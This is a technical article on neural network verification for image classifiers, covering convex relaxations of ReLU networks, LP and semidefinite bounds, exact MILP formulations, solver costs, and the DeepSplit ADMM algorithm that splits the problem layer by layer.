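# Operator splitting methods for solving convex relaxations in neural network verification

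## The worst-case problem and its convex relaxations

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The difference matters for image classifiers because pixel changes, often too small for a person to see, can change the label the network assigns. A verifier tries to prove that no such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, exist within a stated range of changes.

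Answering the question exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so many methods replace it with an easier convex problem whose answer can err only on the side of caution. For large networks, even this problem is too big for standard solvers. Operator splitting algorithms divide an optimization problem into parts, apply a simple update to each part separately, and repeat until the parts' solutions agree. *DeepSplit* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2021) splits the convex verification problem layer by layer into small pieces and runs the updates on a graphics processor (GPU).

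### The verification problem

Let f be the network, X the set of allowed inputs, and J a specification function, which takes the network's output and returns a single number. Chen and colleagues write the verification problem as

minimize J(f(x)) over all x in X.

The function J is chosen so that a value of zero or more means the output is acceptable. If the minimum is at least zero, no input in X violates the property. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. X is assumed to be a closed convex set and J a convex function, so the network is the only source of difficulty.

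Robust classification fits this form. A classifier with n classes returns n scores and picks the class with the highest. Take an image x₀ that the network labels correctly as class t, and let X be the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. A wrong class i can score at least as high as t only if f_t(x) − f_i(x) is zero or negative somewhere in X. Verification therefore minimizes this difference over X for each of the n − 1 wrong classes, and J is linear in each problem. The network is robust at x₀ if all n − 1 minima are positive. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, there are nine problems per image.

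### Bounds from two sides

For any x in X, J(f(x)) is an upper bound on the minimum. An attack searches for an x that makes this value as low as possible. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a gradient step that lowers J and, if the step has left X, moves back to the nearest point of X. It is usually run from several random starting points. If any value is negative, the property is false, but a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an eight that kept its correct label through 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

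A verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum, and if that bound is positive, the property holds. Some tools search for upper and lower bounds together. For example, *E-Globe* (2026) describes a method that stops as soon as the upper bound turns negative or the lower bound turns positive.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. A PGD attack that answers "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because it will find none where none exists, but it is not sound. Verifiers built on convex relaxations are sound but incomplete, because they never certify a false property but leave some true ones unproved. Verifiers that are both sound and complete search through the network's possible on/off patterns, and their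 running time can grow exponentially.

Soundness here concerns the network as a function on the real numbers. A deployed network computes in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of a summation can change its result. Szász and colleagues built networks in which such details of the deployment environment trigger hidden behaviour, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it. This limitation applies to exact verifiers as much as to relaxed ones, and it means that a property proved for the real-valued function may not hold for the running system.

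Papers on classifiers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust over all of X. An undecided input counts as a failure. Gowal and colleagues, who report the complement as verified error rate, gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a linear relaxation, and counted the image as attackable if neither produced an answer. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper bound. When the two are far apart, either the attack was too weak or the verifier's bounds were too loose, but it is impossible to tell which from these figures alone.

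### From the ReLU to a triangle

To see what a relaxation changes, write the network as a list of equations. For a network with m linear layers,

h₀ = x,

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ for k = 1, …, m,

hₖ = ReLU(zₖ) for k = 1, …, m − 1,

f(x) = zₘ.

Here Wₖ and bₖ are the weights and biases of layer k. The most common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), applied to each coordinate separately. The vector zₖ holds the inputs to the activation functions, or pre-activations, and hₖ holds their outputs. We can equivalently minimize J(zₘ) over every z and h, with the equations as constraints.

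The linear equations preserve convexity, but even one ReLU equation can make the set of feasible points non-convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The graph of the ReLU is not convex because (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on it but their midpoint (0, ½) does not, since ReLU(0) = 0. When the feasible set is non-convex, a descent method may stop at a local minimum well above the global minimum, which is the one needed for a proof.

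The remedy is to replace the graph with a convex set that contains it. This requires pre-activation bounds, numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in X. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always passes its input through and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it always returns h = 0. In both cases the equation is already linear, and the usual word for such a neuron is stable. The remaining case is the unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u. Between l and u its graph consists of a segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and another from (0, 0) to (u, u), so the smallest convex set containing it is the triangle with those three corners. Two of its sides are the lines h = 0 and h = z. The remaining side joins (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l). The triangle relaxation therefore consists of the inequalities

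h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used these constraints to speed up an exact search. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) dropped the search and derived guarantees directly from the relaxed problem.

When J is linear and X is a box, replacing every ReLU equation with its triangle turns the problem into a linear program, called the LP relaxation. Every combination of values that the real network can produce still satisfies the constraints, so the LP's minimum cannot exceed the true one. A positive LP minimum therefore proves that the true minimum is positive, but a negative one is inconclusive because the minimizing point may contain values of h that no input produces. In Wong and Kolter's geometric picture, the outputs reachable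 from X form a non-convex set, and the LP relaxation minimizes J over a convex set that contains it.

The looseness of the relaxation depends on l and u. The triangle has area −lu/2, and the error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to −lu/(u − l). For bounds of −2 and 2, the area is 2 and the largest error is 1. For bounds of −1 and 1, both are ½. As l rises to zero, the triangle shrinks to a segment and the error vanishes. Errors also accumulate across layers, because slack in one layer widens the range of pre-activations in the next and so enlarges the triangles there. Roth (2021) notes in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* that tighter pre-activation bounds reduce the number of robust inputs a verifier fails to certify.

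Finding exact pre-activation bounds is as hard as the original problem, except in the first layer, where simple arithmetic gives them if the input set is a box. For a later layer, one can minimize and maximize each coordinate of zₖ subject to the relaxed constraints of the layers before it, which is a verification problem on a shortened network. Ehlers started with rough bounds from interval arithmetic, solved the LP to tighten them for every node, and rebuilt the triangles, repeating the process if desired. Each pass takes two linear programs per neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that practical networks can have millions of neurons, and most methods instead use valid but wider bounds that take less computation.

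### A property the LP cannot prove

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the loss. Let

f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

let both inputs range over [−1, 1], and suppose the property is that f(x) is never negative.

We can find the true minimum by hand. If both arguments are positive, the two ReLU terms add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, that term alone is at most 2. The minimum of f is therefore 0.5, attained along the whole edge x₁ = 1, and the property holds.

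Now the LP. The pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range over exactly [−2, 2], and the upper sides of the two triangles are h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. Adding them gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

and hence a lower bound of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The LP attains this value, for instance at x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. On that input the real network has h₁ = h₂ = 1. The property is true and the LP cannot prove it.

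The pre-activation bounds of −2 and 2 are already exact, so the gap comes from relaxing each neuron separately. As Roth explains, this discards the correlations between neurons in the same layer. Here, the relaxation lets both neurons exceed their true outputs at the same input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) traces part of the weakness to the choice of variables. The triangle is the smallest convex set in the plane of z and h, but a neuron depends on a vector of inputs, and the smallest convex set in those variables can be far tighter. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) never exceeds 1 + x₂ on the box, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding these two inequalities to the LP limits h₁ + h₂ to at most 2, which recovers the exact minimum of 0.5. However, a neuron with many inputs can have very many such inequalities. Semidefinite relaxations, and branch and bound, which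 splits the problem into cases, also aim to reduce this gap, but they require more computation.

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) call the limit on methods that relax one neuron at a time the single-neuron convex barrier. Rewriting the network does not always overcome this limit. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation.

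Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, with discouraging results. On networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they estimated the largest ε at which an image has no adversarial example. Solving the LP to optimality, with the best pre-activation bounds the triangle allows, raised the provable ε only slightly above what Wong and Kolter's much faster method gave. The ε at which PGD found a counterexample was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger. They could solve the LP exactly only on small networks, so their results don't show how much an exact solution would help on larger ones.

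### Valid bounds without solving the LP

A verifier can get a valid bound from the LP without solving it. In the example, instead of enforcing the upper sides of the triangles, h₁ − z₁/2 − 1 ≤ 0 and h₂ − z₂/2 − 1 ≤ 0, we can add their left-hand sides to the objective, each multiplied by a number μ ≥ 0. We then minimize over the inputs in the box and over h₁ and h₂ anywhere in [0, 2]. The added terms are zero or negative at every point that satisfies the LP's constraints, so the new minimum cannot exceed the LP's. This is called weak duality, μ is called a multiplier, and the new minimum is called a dual bound. The bound is −1.5 with μ = 0, −1 with μ = ½, and −0.5, the LP's own minimum, with μ = 1. With μ = 2 it drops to −3.5, which is useless but still valid. Multipliers for equations may also be negative. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues,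 2020) used weak duality to get a valid bound even when the search for good multipliers was interrupted. Salman and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the best multipliers give a bound equal to the LP's minimum.

Interval bounds take the least computation, about as much as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues describe each layer's values by a box with centre vector c and radius vector r. A linear layer maps the centre to Wc + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and a ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval. In the example, this puts each pre-activation in [−2, 2] and each ReLU output in [0, 2], so the lower bound on f is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This is 1 below the LP bound because the calculation allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2 together, although the first requires the input (1, 1) and the second requires (1, −1). Interval bounds are often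 too loose to prove anything about an arbitrary network, but the strength of a bounding method depends partly on how the network was trained. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight interval bounds, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3 they lowered the best verified error rate from 19.32% to 8.05%.

Bound propagation lies between interval bounds and the LP. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN, which gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound can be the top side of the triangle, while a single line h ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1, replaces the two lower sides. CROWN works backwards from the output. To bound the output from below, it replaces each h that has a negative coefficient with its upper line and each h that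 has a positive coefficient with its lower line, rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the input x remains. The minimum of a linear function over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In the example, both coefficients of h are −1, so CROWN uses both upper lines and obtains f(x) ≥ 0.5 − x₁, whose minimum is −0.5.

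That matches the LP, but only because the example never needs a lower line. Consider ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−1, 1], where a stable neuron can supply the −x/2 term. The LP finds the true minimum of 0 because it enforces both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x. Bound propagation must use a single slope, and both α = 0 and α = 1 give −0.5. Only α = ½ gives 0, which is why later versions optimize the slopes. Salman and colleagues showed that bound propagation solves the relaxed problem greedily, so with the same pre-activation bounds it can match the LP but never give a tighter bound. Its speed has nonetheless made it the leading method. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), tools based on it have won every recent edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

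## Why standard solvers fail on large networks

Bound propagation leads in large part because the alternatives take more time and memory. Exact verification is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time on some networks. The LP relaxation can be solved in polynomial time, but for a network with tens of thousands of neurons, solving one program can still take hours and require more memory than the computer has. Operator splitting is a way around these time and memory limits, but exact verification remains NP-complete.

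### What NP-completeness implies

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Such a problem is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. In verifying a ReLU network, the yes-or-no problem is whether a counterexample exists.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave a proof that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, an input that violates the property being verified, is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. The original proof uses the counterexample itself as the certificate, but does not show that some counterexample has few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list,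 each ReLU equation h = max(0, z) becomes either h = z with z ≥ 0 or h = 0 with z ≤ 0, which leaves a linear program. To prove hardness, they build networks that encode logical formulas, so that finding a counterexample means finding true/false values that satisfy the formula. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a network without nonlinear activations computes an affine map, and verifying it is a linear program. Sälzer and Lange show that polynomial time also suffices if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The number of inputs, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, also matters. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that brute-force enumeration scales essentially as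 well with input dimension as any algorithm can.

Unless P = NP, these worst-case results rule out a polynomial-time method that is exact on every network, so any relaxation that a solver can build and solve in polynomial time must leave a gap on some networks. The results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, and Katz and colleagues found that in practice their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Nor do they limit how quickly a verifier can compute a valid bound. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may have to cover exponentially many cases.

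### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

The usual exact formulation is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, add a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Stable neurons don't need the variable a. Sälzer and Lange point out that the encoding requires finite bounds for each neuron, which are guaranteed only if the input set is bounded.

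If a can take any value from 0 to 1, some value of a satisfies the last two inequalities exactly when h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. The LP relaxation is therefore this MILP without the whole-number condition. A MILP solver typically starts from the LP, picks a neuron, and solves one LP with a = 0 and another with a = 1. It drops a case once the LP bound settles it and splits the others further. A network with n unstable neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is four in the two-neuron example of the previous section and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

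Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, avoids much of this splitting. It lets a neuron violate h = ReLU(z) temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and only occasionally splits a neuron into its on and off cases. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. But Salman and colleagues noted in 2019 that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change to one input of a network this size.

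An exact solver's running time also depends on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues ran a MILP solver with a limit of 3,600 seconds on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. At ε = 0.1, the solver left about 18% of the test images undecided for a network trained on PGD attacks, but decided all of them for a network of the same shape trained to have a tight LP bound. Branch-and-bound tools have since handled much larger networks, but they also need a bound for each subproblem, so efficient bounding matters for exact verification too.

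### The size of the linear program

Chen and colleagues tested DeepSplit on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A neuron in a convolutional layer reads only a small patch of the previous layer, and all neurons in the same output channel use the same weights. The sizes of the hidden layers follow from the architecture:

| Hidden layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Distinct weights | Matrix entries |
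|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32,768 | 27 | 864 | 0.8 million |
| Convolution 2 | 8,192 | 512 | 16,384 | 3.9 million |
| Convolution 3 | 16,384 | 288 | 18,432 | 4.3 million |
| Convolution 4 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 3.7 million |
| Fully connected 1 | 512 | 4,096 | 2,097,152 | 2.1 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 512 | 512 | 262,144 | 0.3 million |

The last column gives the number of nonzero weights when each layer is written as a matrix, excluding weights that apply to the padding at the image border.

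The network has 62,464 hidden neurons. With a separate z and h for each of them, plus the 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the LP has 128,010 variables and 62,474 equations. Substituting the equations into the inequalities leaves 65,536 variables. If every neuron is unstable, the triangles contribute 187,392 inequalities, in addition to the limits on the inputs. Each stable neuron reduces this count, because a single equation replaces its three inequalities.

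This program's matrix has about 15 million nonzero weights, which fit in a few hundred megabytes of storage, but problems arise when a solver works with them.

### What an LP solver does at each step

General solvers mostly rely on one of two algorithms. The simplex method uses the fact that if a linear program like this one has a minimum, some corner of the feasible set attains it. The method starts at a corner, moves along edges to neighbouring corners that are no worse, and stops when no edge leads to an improvement. Katz and colleagues describe how the solver writes some variables, called basic variables, as linear combinations of the others, and how each move, or pivot, swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. In practice, the solver keeps a factorization of the matrix that defines the current corner and updates it after every pivot.

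The number of pivots in the simplex method usually grows with the number of constraints, and it is exponential for specially constructed programs, whereas other algorithms guarantee polynomial time. An LP of this size may need hundreds of thousands of pivots, which can't run in parallel because each one starts from the corner that the previous pivot reached.

An interior-point method stays strictly inside the feasible set and typically reaches the optimum in a few dozen steps, but each step is expensive. Let each row of a matrix G hold the coefficients of one inequality. To find the direction of the next step, the solver has to solve a linear system with the matrix

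GᵀDG,

where D is a diagonal matrix of positive weights that change at every step. An entry of GᵀDG is generally nonzero if its two variables appear together in some inequality. A neuron in the first fully connected layer reads 4,096 outputs of the layer before, so its inequalities alone fill a block of 4,096 × 4,096 entries. That is nearly 17 million, more than all the matrix entries in the table together.

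The solver then factorizes GᵀDG into triangular matrices by eliminating one variable at a time. Eliminating a variable links all the remaining variables that were linked to it to each other, so some zero entries become nonzero. A good elimination order limits this fill-in, but each layer's patches overlap and the fully connected layers link everything below them, so much of the matrix can still fill in. In the worst case, the factor has 2.1 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes in double precision. Computing it takes about 9 × 10¹³ operations, or 16 minutes at 10¹¹ operations per second, and the solver must repeat this at every step because D changes. A large server can hold such a factor, but many desktop computers cannot, and each program solved in parallel needs its own.

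Factorization also loses the structure that makes convolutions efficient. The four convolutional layers have only 101,216 distinct weights, which a GPU applies at every position of the image. An LP solver works from a list of inequalities that repeats these weights for each position, producing almost 13 million entries. The matrix GᵀDG does not preserve even this repetition, because D scales each neuron's inequalities differently.

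Factorization offers some parallelism, since the solver can eliminate unconnected variables at the same time. But the work consists of irregular pieces that depend on one another's results, which suits a few CPU cores better than the thousands of simple units on a GPU. Most general GPU solvers for linear programs avoid factorization altogether.

Chen and colleagues state that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, cannot feasibly solve the LP relaxation of their CIFAR-10 network. They give no running time or memory figure for the failure, so it is unclear by how much the LP exceeded what Gurobi could handle.

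### Thousands of programs per image

Verifying a single image can require solving thousands of linear programs. Tightening the pre-activation bounds with linear programming takes two programs per hidden neuron. Chen and colleagues used an MNIST network with hidden layers of 600, 400, 200 and 100 neurons, which gives 2 × 1,300 = 2,600 programs. Verifying the image then takes another nine, one per wrong class. Interval arithmetic could replace the 1,200 programs for the first layer.

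For the CIFAR-10 network, the same procedure requires solving 124,937 programs per image. Even at one second each, solving them one after another would take almost 35 hours. The programs for neurons in early layers are smaller because they include only the layers up to that neuron.

Programs within a layer don't depend on one another, so Salman and colleagues spread them over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. The layers must be handled in order, because each layer's programs use triangles built from the bounds of earlier layers. If the bounds come from bound propagation instead, they are wider, but only the nine final programs need to be solved. Chen and colleagues used such bounds for the CIFAR-10 network, so their statement about Gurobi applies only to these nine programs.

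More recently, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the relaxation with the tightest pre-activation bounds on nine MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Solving it took 75 seconds per image on a small fully connected network and 0.6 hours on a small convolutional one. Six of the nine networks took too long to evaluate. The input sets were ℓ₂ balls, which limit the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the programs were not purely linear, but the count per neuron is the same.

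### Why a semidefinite relaxation costs more

An SDP relaxation adds information about products of neuron values. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the observation that h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h² = hz.

The SDP relaxation uses a vector v, which contains the number 1, the inputs and all hidden outputs, and a matrix P that stands for vvᵀ, the table of all pairwise products of v's entries. The three conditions are linear in the entries of P. Requiring P to equal vvᵀ would make the problem non-convex again, so the SDP only requires P to be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w.

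The two-neuron example shows what the products add. The equation h₁² = h₁z₁ can be rewritten as (h₁ − z₁/2)² = z₁²/4, and the same holds for the second neuron. The two squares add up to (z₁² + z₂²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which is at most 1, so h₁ − z₁/2 and h₂ − z₂/2 add up to at most √2. Since z₁/2 + z₂/2 = x₁ ≤ 1, it follows that

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

This gives f(x) ≥ 0.08, whereas the LP gave a lower bound of −0.5. Each step also holds in the SDP, whose variables include the squares and products, so the SDP proves the property that the LP could not.

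The drawback is the size of P, whose distinct entries are the unknowns of the problem. One of the networks that Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons. Its LP needs 1,134 variables, while P has 1,135 rows and 644,680 distinct entries. For the CIFAR-10 network, P would have 65,537 rows and more than two billion distinct entries. The semidefinite condition couples all these unknowns, so an interior-point solver has to factorize dense matrices of this size at every step.

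Raghunathan and colleagues report average times of about 25 minutes per image for the SDP and 5 minutes for the LP on a 4-core CPU, using networks with at most 500 hidden neurons. According to Chiu and colleagues, running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. P has more than 50 times as many rows for the CIFAR-10 network as for these small networks, so at that rate the SDP would take about six years per image. Specialized solvers and GPUs help, but Chiu and colleagues still consider SDP methods computationally impractical above 10,000 neurons. The only SDP method they ran directly on the verification problem finished on just one of their nine networks, the small fully connected one, where it took 0.3 hours per image.

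## Splitting the network into layers with ADMM

General solvers treat the LP relaxation as one large program, but each of its constraints involves only one layer, and neighbouring layers share only the values that pass between them. DeepSplit, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, gives each layer its own copies of these shared values. It alternates between solving a small problem for each layer separately and adjusting the copies, until the copies match. It converges to the same minimum as the simplex method or an interior-point method, without factorizing a matrix for the whole network.

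### Two copies of the values between layers

Chen and colleagues count every operation as a layer of its own, whether it is a linear map, a convolution or an activation function. If the operations are φ₀, …, φₚ₋₁, the network is

x₀ = x,

xₖ₊₁ = φₖ(xₖ) for k = 0, …, p − 1,

f(x) = xₚ.

A ReLU network with m linear layers has p = 2m − 1 operations. The odd-numbered vectors x₁, x₃, … hold the pre-activations, and the even-numbered vectors x₂, x₄, … hold the ReLU outputs. The CIFAR-10 network whose LP has 128,010 variables consists of seven linear layers and six ReLU layers, so p = 13.

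The verification problem is to minimize J(xₚ) subject to these equations, with x₀ in X. Each hidden vector xₖ appears in two equations, as the output of φₖ₋₁ and as the input of φₖ. The layers can't be handled separately in this form, because a change to xₖ that satisfies one equation may violate the other.

Chen and colleagues therefore introduce a vector yₖ for the input of φₖ and a vector zₖ for its output. (From here on, zₖ no longer means a pre-activation.) The problem becomes

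minimize J(xₚ) subject to x₀ in X and, for k = 0, …, p − 1,

yₖ = xₖ,

zₖ = φₖ(yₖ),

xₖ₊₁ = zₖ.

The first and last equations are consensus constraints, which require two copies of the same variable to be equal. A hidden xₖ has two copies: zₖ₋₁, the output of the layer before it, and yₖ, the input of the layer after it. Chen and colleagues describe this as inserting identity layers, which return their input unchanged, between the network's layers.

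Eliminating the copies gives back the original problem, so the minimum is the same. The number of variables roughly triples, from 128,010 to 380,948 for the CIFAR-10 network. In exchange, the equation for φₖ now contains only yₖ and zₖ, which appear in no other layer's equation.

The equations zₖ = φₖ(yₖ) still make the problem non-convex. The relaxation replaces each equation with the constraint that (yₖ, zₖ) lies in a convex set Sₖ, which must contain every pair the layer can produce from inputs within its known bounds. A linear layer zₖ = Wyₖ + b already defines a convex set, so Sₖ is that set. For a ReLU layer, Sₖ imposes the triangle relaxation on each unstable neuron, with y as the neuron's input and z as its output. When J is linear and X is a box, the relaxed problem is the LP relaxation with extra copies of its variables.

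The choice of Sₖ, not the algorithm that solves the relaxed problem, determines how tight the bound can be. On the earlier two-neuron network, DeepSplit with triangle relaxations would converge to the LP minimum of −0.5 and fail to prove the property, even though it is true. If Sₖ were the region between one upper and one lower line per neuron, as in bound propagation, the same algorithm would solve a looser relaxation.

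### Multipliers and a penalty for disagreement

Only the consensus constraints connect the layers. With multipliers αₖ and βₖ, we can move them into the objective, as in the earlier dual bounds. The new objective, called the Lagrangian, is

J(xₚ) + Σ αₖᵀ(xₖ − yₖ) + Σ βₖᵀ(xₖ₊₁ − zₖ),

where both sums run over k = 0, …, p − 1. The conditions that x₀ lies in X and (yₖ, zₖ) lies in Sₖ remain. For fixed multipliers, each xₖ and each pair (yₖ, zₖ) has its own terms, so minimizing the Lagrangian breaks up into one small problem for each of them. Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, trace this approach, dual decomposition, back to at least the early 1960s. It alternates between minimizing the Lagrangian and adjusting the multipliers in proportion to the remaining disagreement.

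For this problem, however, dual decomposition usually fails at the first step. A hidden xₖ has no constraints of its own and enters the Lagrangian only through the linear term (αₖ + βₖ₋₁)ᵀxₖ. Unless αₖ + βₖ₋₁ is zero, this term is unbounded below and has no minimum. The minimization over xₚ can fail in the same way. For example, if the network is a single ReLU and J(x₁) = −x₁, the terms containing x₁ add up to (β₀ − 1)x₁, which has a minimum only when β₀ = 1.

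A remedy from the late 1960s adds a penalty on the disagreement between copies, (ρ/2)‖xₖ − yₖ‖² and (ρ/2)‖xₖ₊₁ − zₖ‖², where ρ > 0 is the penalty parameter. These terms are zero whenever the copies agree, so they don't change the solution. But they grow faster than any linear term can fall, so a minimum over each xₖ now exists.

The formulas become shorter with the scaled multipliers λₖ = αₖ/ρ and μₖ = βₖ/ρ. For r = xₖ − yₖ, completing the square gives

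αₖᵀr + (ρ/2)‖r‖² = (ρ/2)(‖r + λₖ‖² − ‖λₖ‖²),

and the same works for βₖ. The result is the augmented Lagrangian,

L = J(xₚ) + (ρ/2) Σ (‖xₖ − yₖ + λₖ‖² − ‖λₖ‖²) + (ρ/2) Σ (‖xₖ₊₁ − zₖ + μₖ‖² − ‖μₖ‖²),

again with x₀ in X and each (yₖ, zₖ) in Sₖ.

### Why the updates alternate

The penalty restores the minimum but connects the layers again. Expanding ‖xₖ − yₖ + λₖ‖² produces the product xₖᵀyₖ, so the best xₖ depends on yₖ and the best yₖ depends on xₖ. The variables form a chain,

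x₀ – y₀ – z₀ – x₁ – y₁ – z₁ – x₂ – … – xₚ,

in which the penalty connects each x to the copies next to it, and the set Sₖ connects yₖ to zₖ. Chen and colleagues note that minimizing L over all the variables at once is as difficult as solving the relaxation directly.

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) avoids this joint minimization. It minimizes L over the x variables with y and z fixed, then over the y and z variables with x fixed, and then updates the multipliers. No two x variables are neighbours in the chain, so each xₖ can be computed separately once y and z are fixed. Once x is fixed, the chain splits into the pairs (y₀, z₀), (y₁, z₁) and so on, one for each layer. A GPU can therefore work on all the layers in parallel, whereas running the network or propagating bounds through it has to go layer by layer.

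The variables yₖ and zₖ must be updated together because Sₖ constrains them jointly. This also keeps the number of groups at two. *Global Convergence of Unmodified 3-Block ADMM* (2015) explains that, for convex problems with two groups, ADMM converges for any positive penalty parameter and from any starting point. With three groups updated in turn, it can diverge.

### The loop

One iteration of DeepSplit consists of five updates, each using the latest values of the other variables:

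1. x₀ ← the point of X nearest to y₀ − λ₀.
2. xₖ ← ½(yₖ − λₖ + zₖ₋₁ − μₖ₋₁), for k = 1, …, p − 1.
3. xₚ ← the minimizer of J(xₚ) + (ρ/2)‖xₚ − zₚ₋₁ + μₚ₋₁‖².
4. (yₖ, zₖ) ← the point of Sₖ nearest to (xₖ + λₖ, xₖ₊₁ + μₖ), for k = 0, …, p − 1.
5. λₖ ← λₖ + xₖ − yₖ and μₖ ← μₖ + xₖ₊₁ − zₖ, for k = 0, …, p − 1.

The first three updates minimize L over x and can run at the same time. The only term of L that depends on x₀ is a multiple of its squared distance from y₀ − λ₀, so the minimizer is the projection of that point onto X. If X is an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel value to its allowed range. For a hidden xₖ, L has two such terms with equal weights, one for each copy of xₖ. Nothing else restricts xₖ, so the minimizer is the midpoint between the two corrected copies, yₖ − λₖ and zₖ₋₁ − μₖ₋₁.

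The third update is a proximal step, which lowers J but also penalizes moving away from a given point. If J is linear with coefficient vector c, the result is

xₚ = zₚ₋₁ − μₚ₋₁ − c/ρ.

In robust classification, the proximal step therefore starts from the corrected copy zₚ₋₁ − μₚ₋₁, lowers the correct class's score by 1/ρ, and raises the wrong class's score by 1/ρ. This is the only step in the loop that uses J. It is also the only one that depends on ρ, because in the projections and averages every term has the same factor ρ/2, which doesn't change the minimizer.

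The effect of J travels back through the network one layer per iteration. It reaches xₚ and then the pair (yₚ₋₁, zₚ₋₁) in the first iteration, xₚ₋₁ in the second, and so on. The CIFAR-10 network has 13 operations, so J can't affect the input image x₀ before iteration 14.

The fourth update projects (xₖ + λₖ, xₖ₊₁ + μₖ) onto Sₖ, because the terms of L that involve yₖ and zₖ add up to a multiple of the squared distance between that point and (yₖ, zₖ). For a ReLU layer, the projection splits further into one two-dimensional problem per neuron, over that neuron's input and output. For a linear layer, it finds the nearest pair that satisfies zₖ = Wyₖ + b, which involves all the layer's neurons together.

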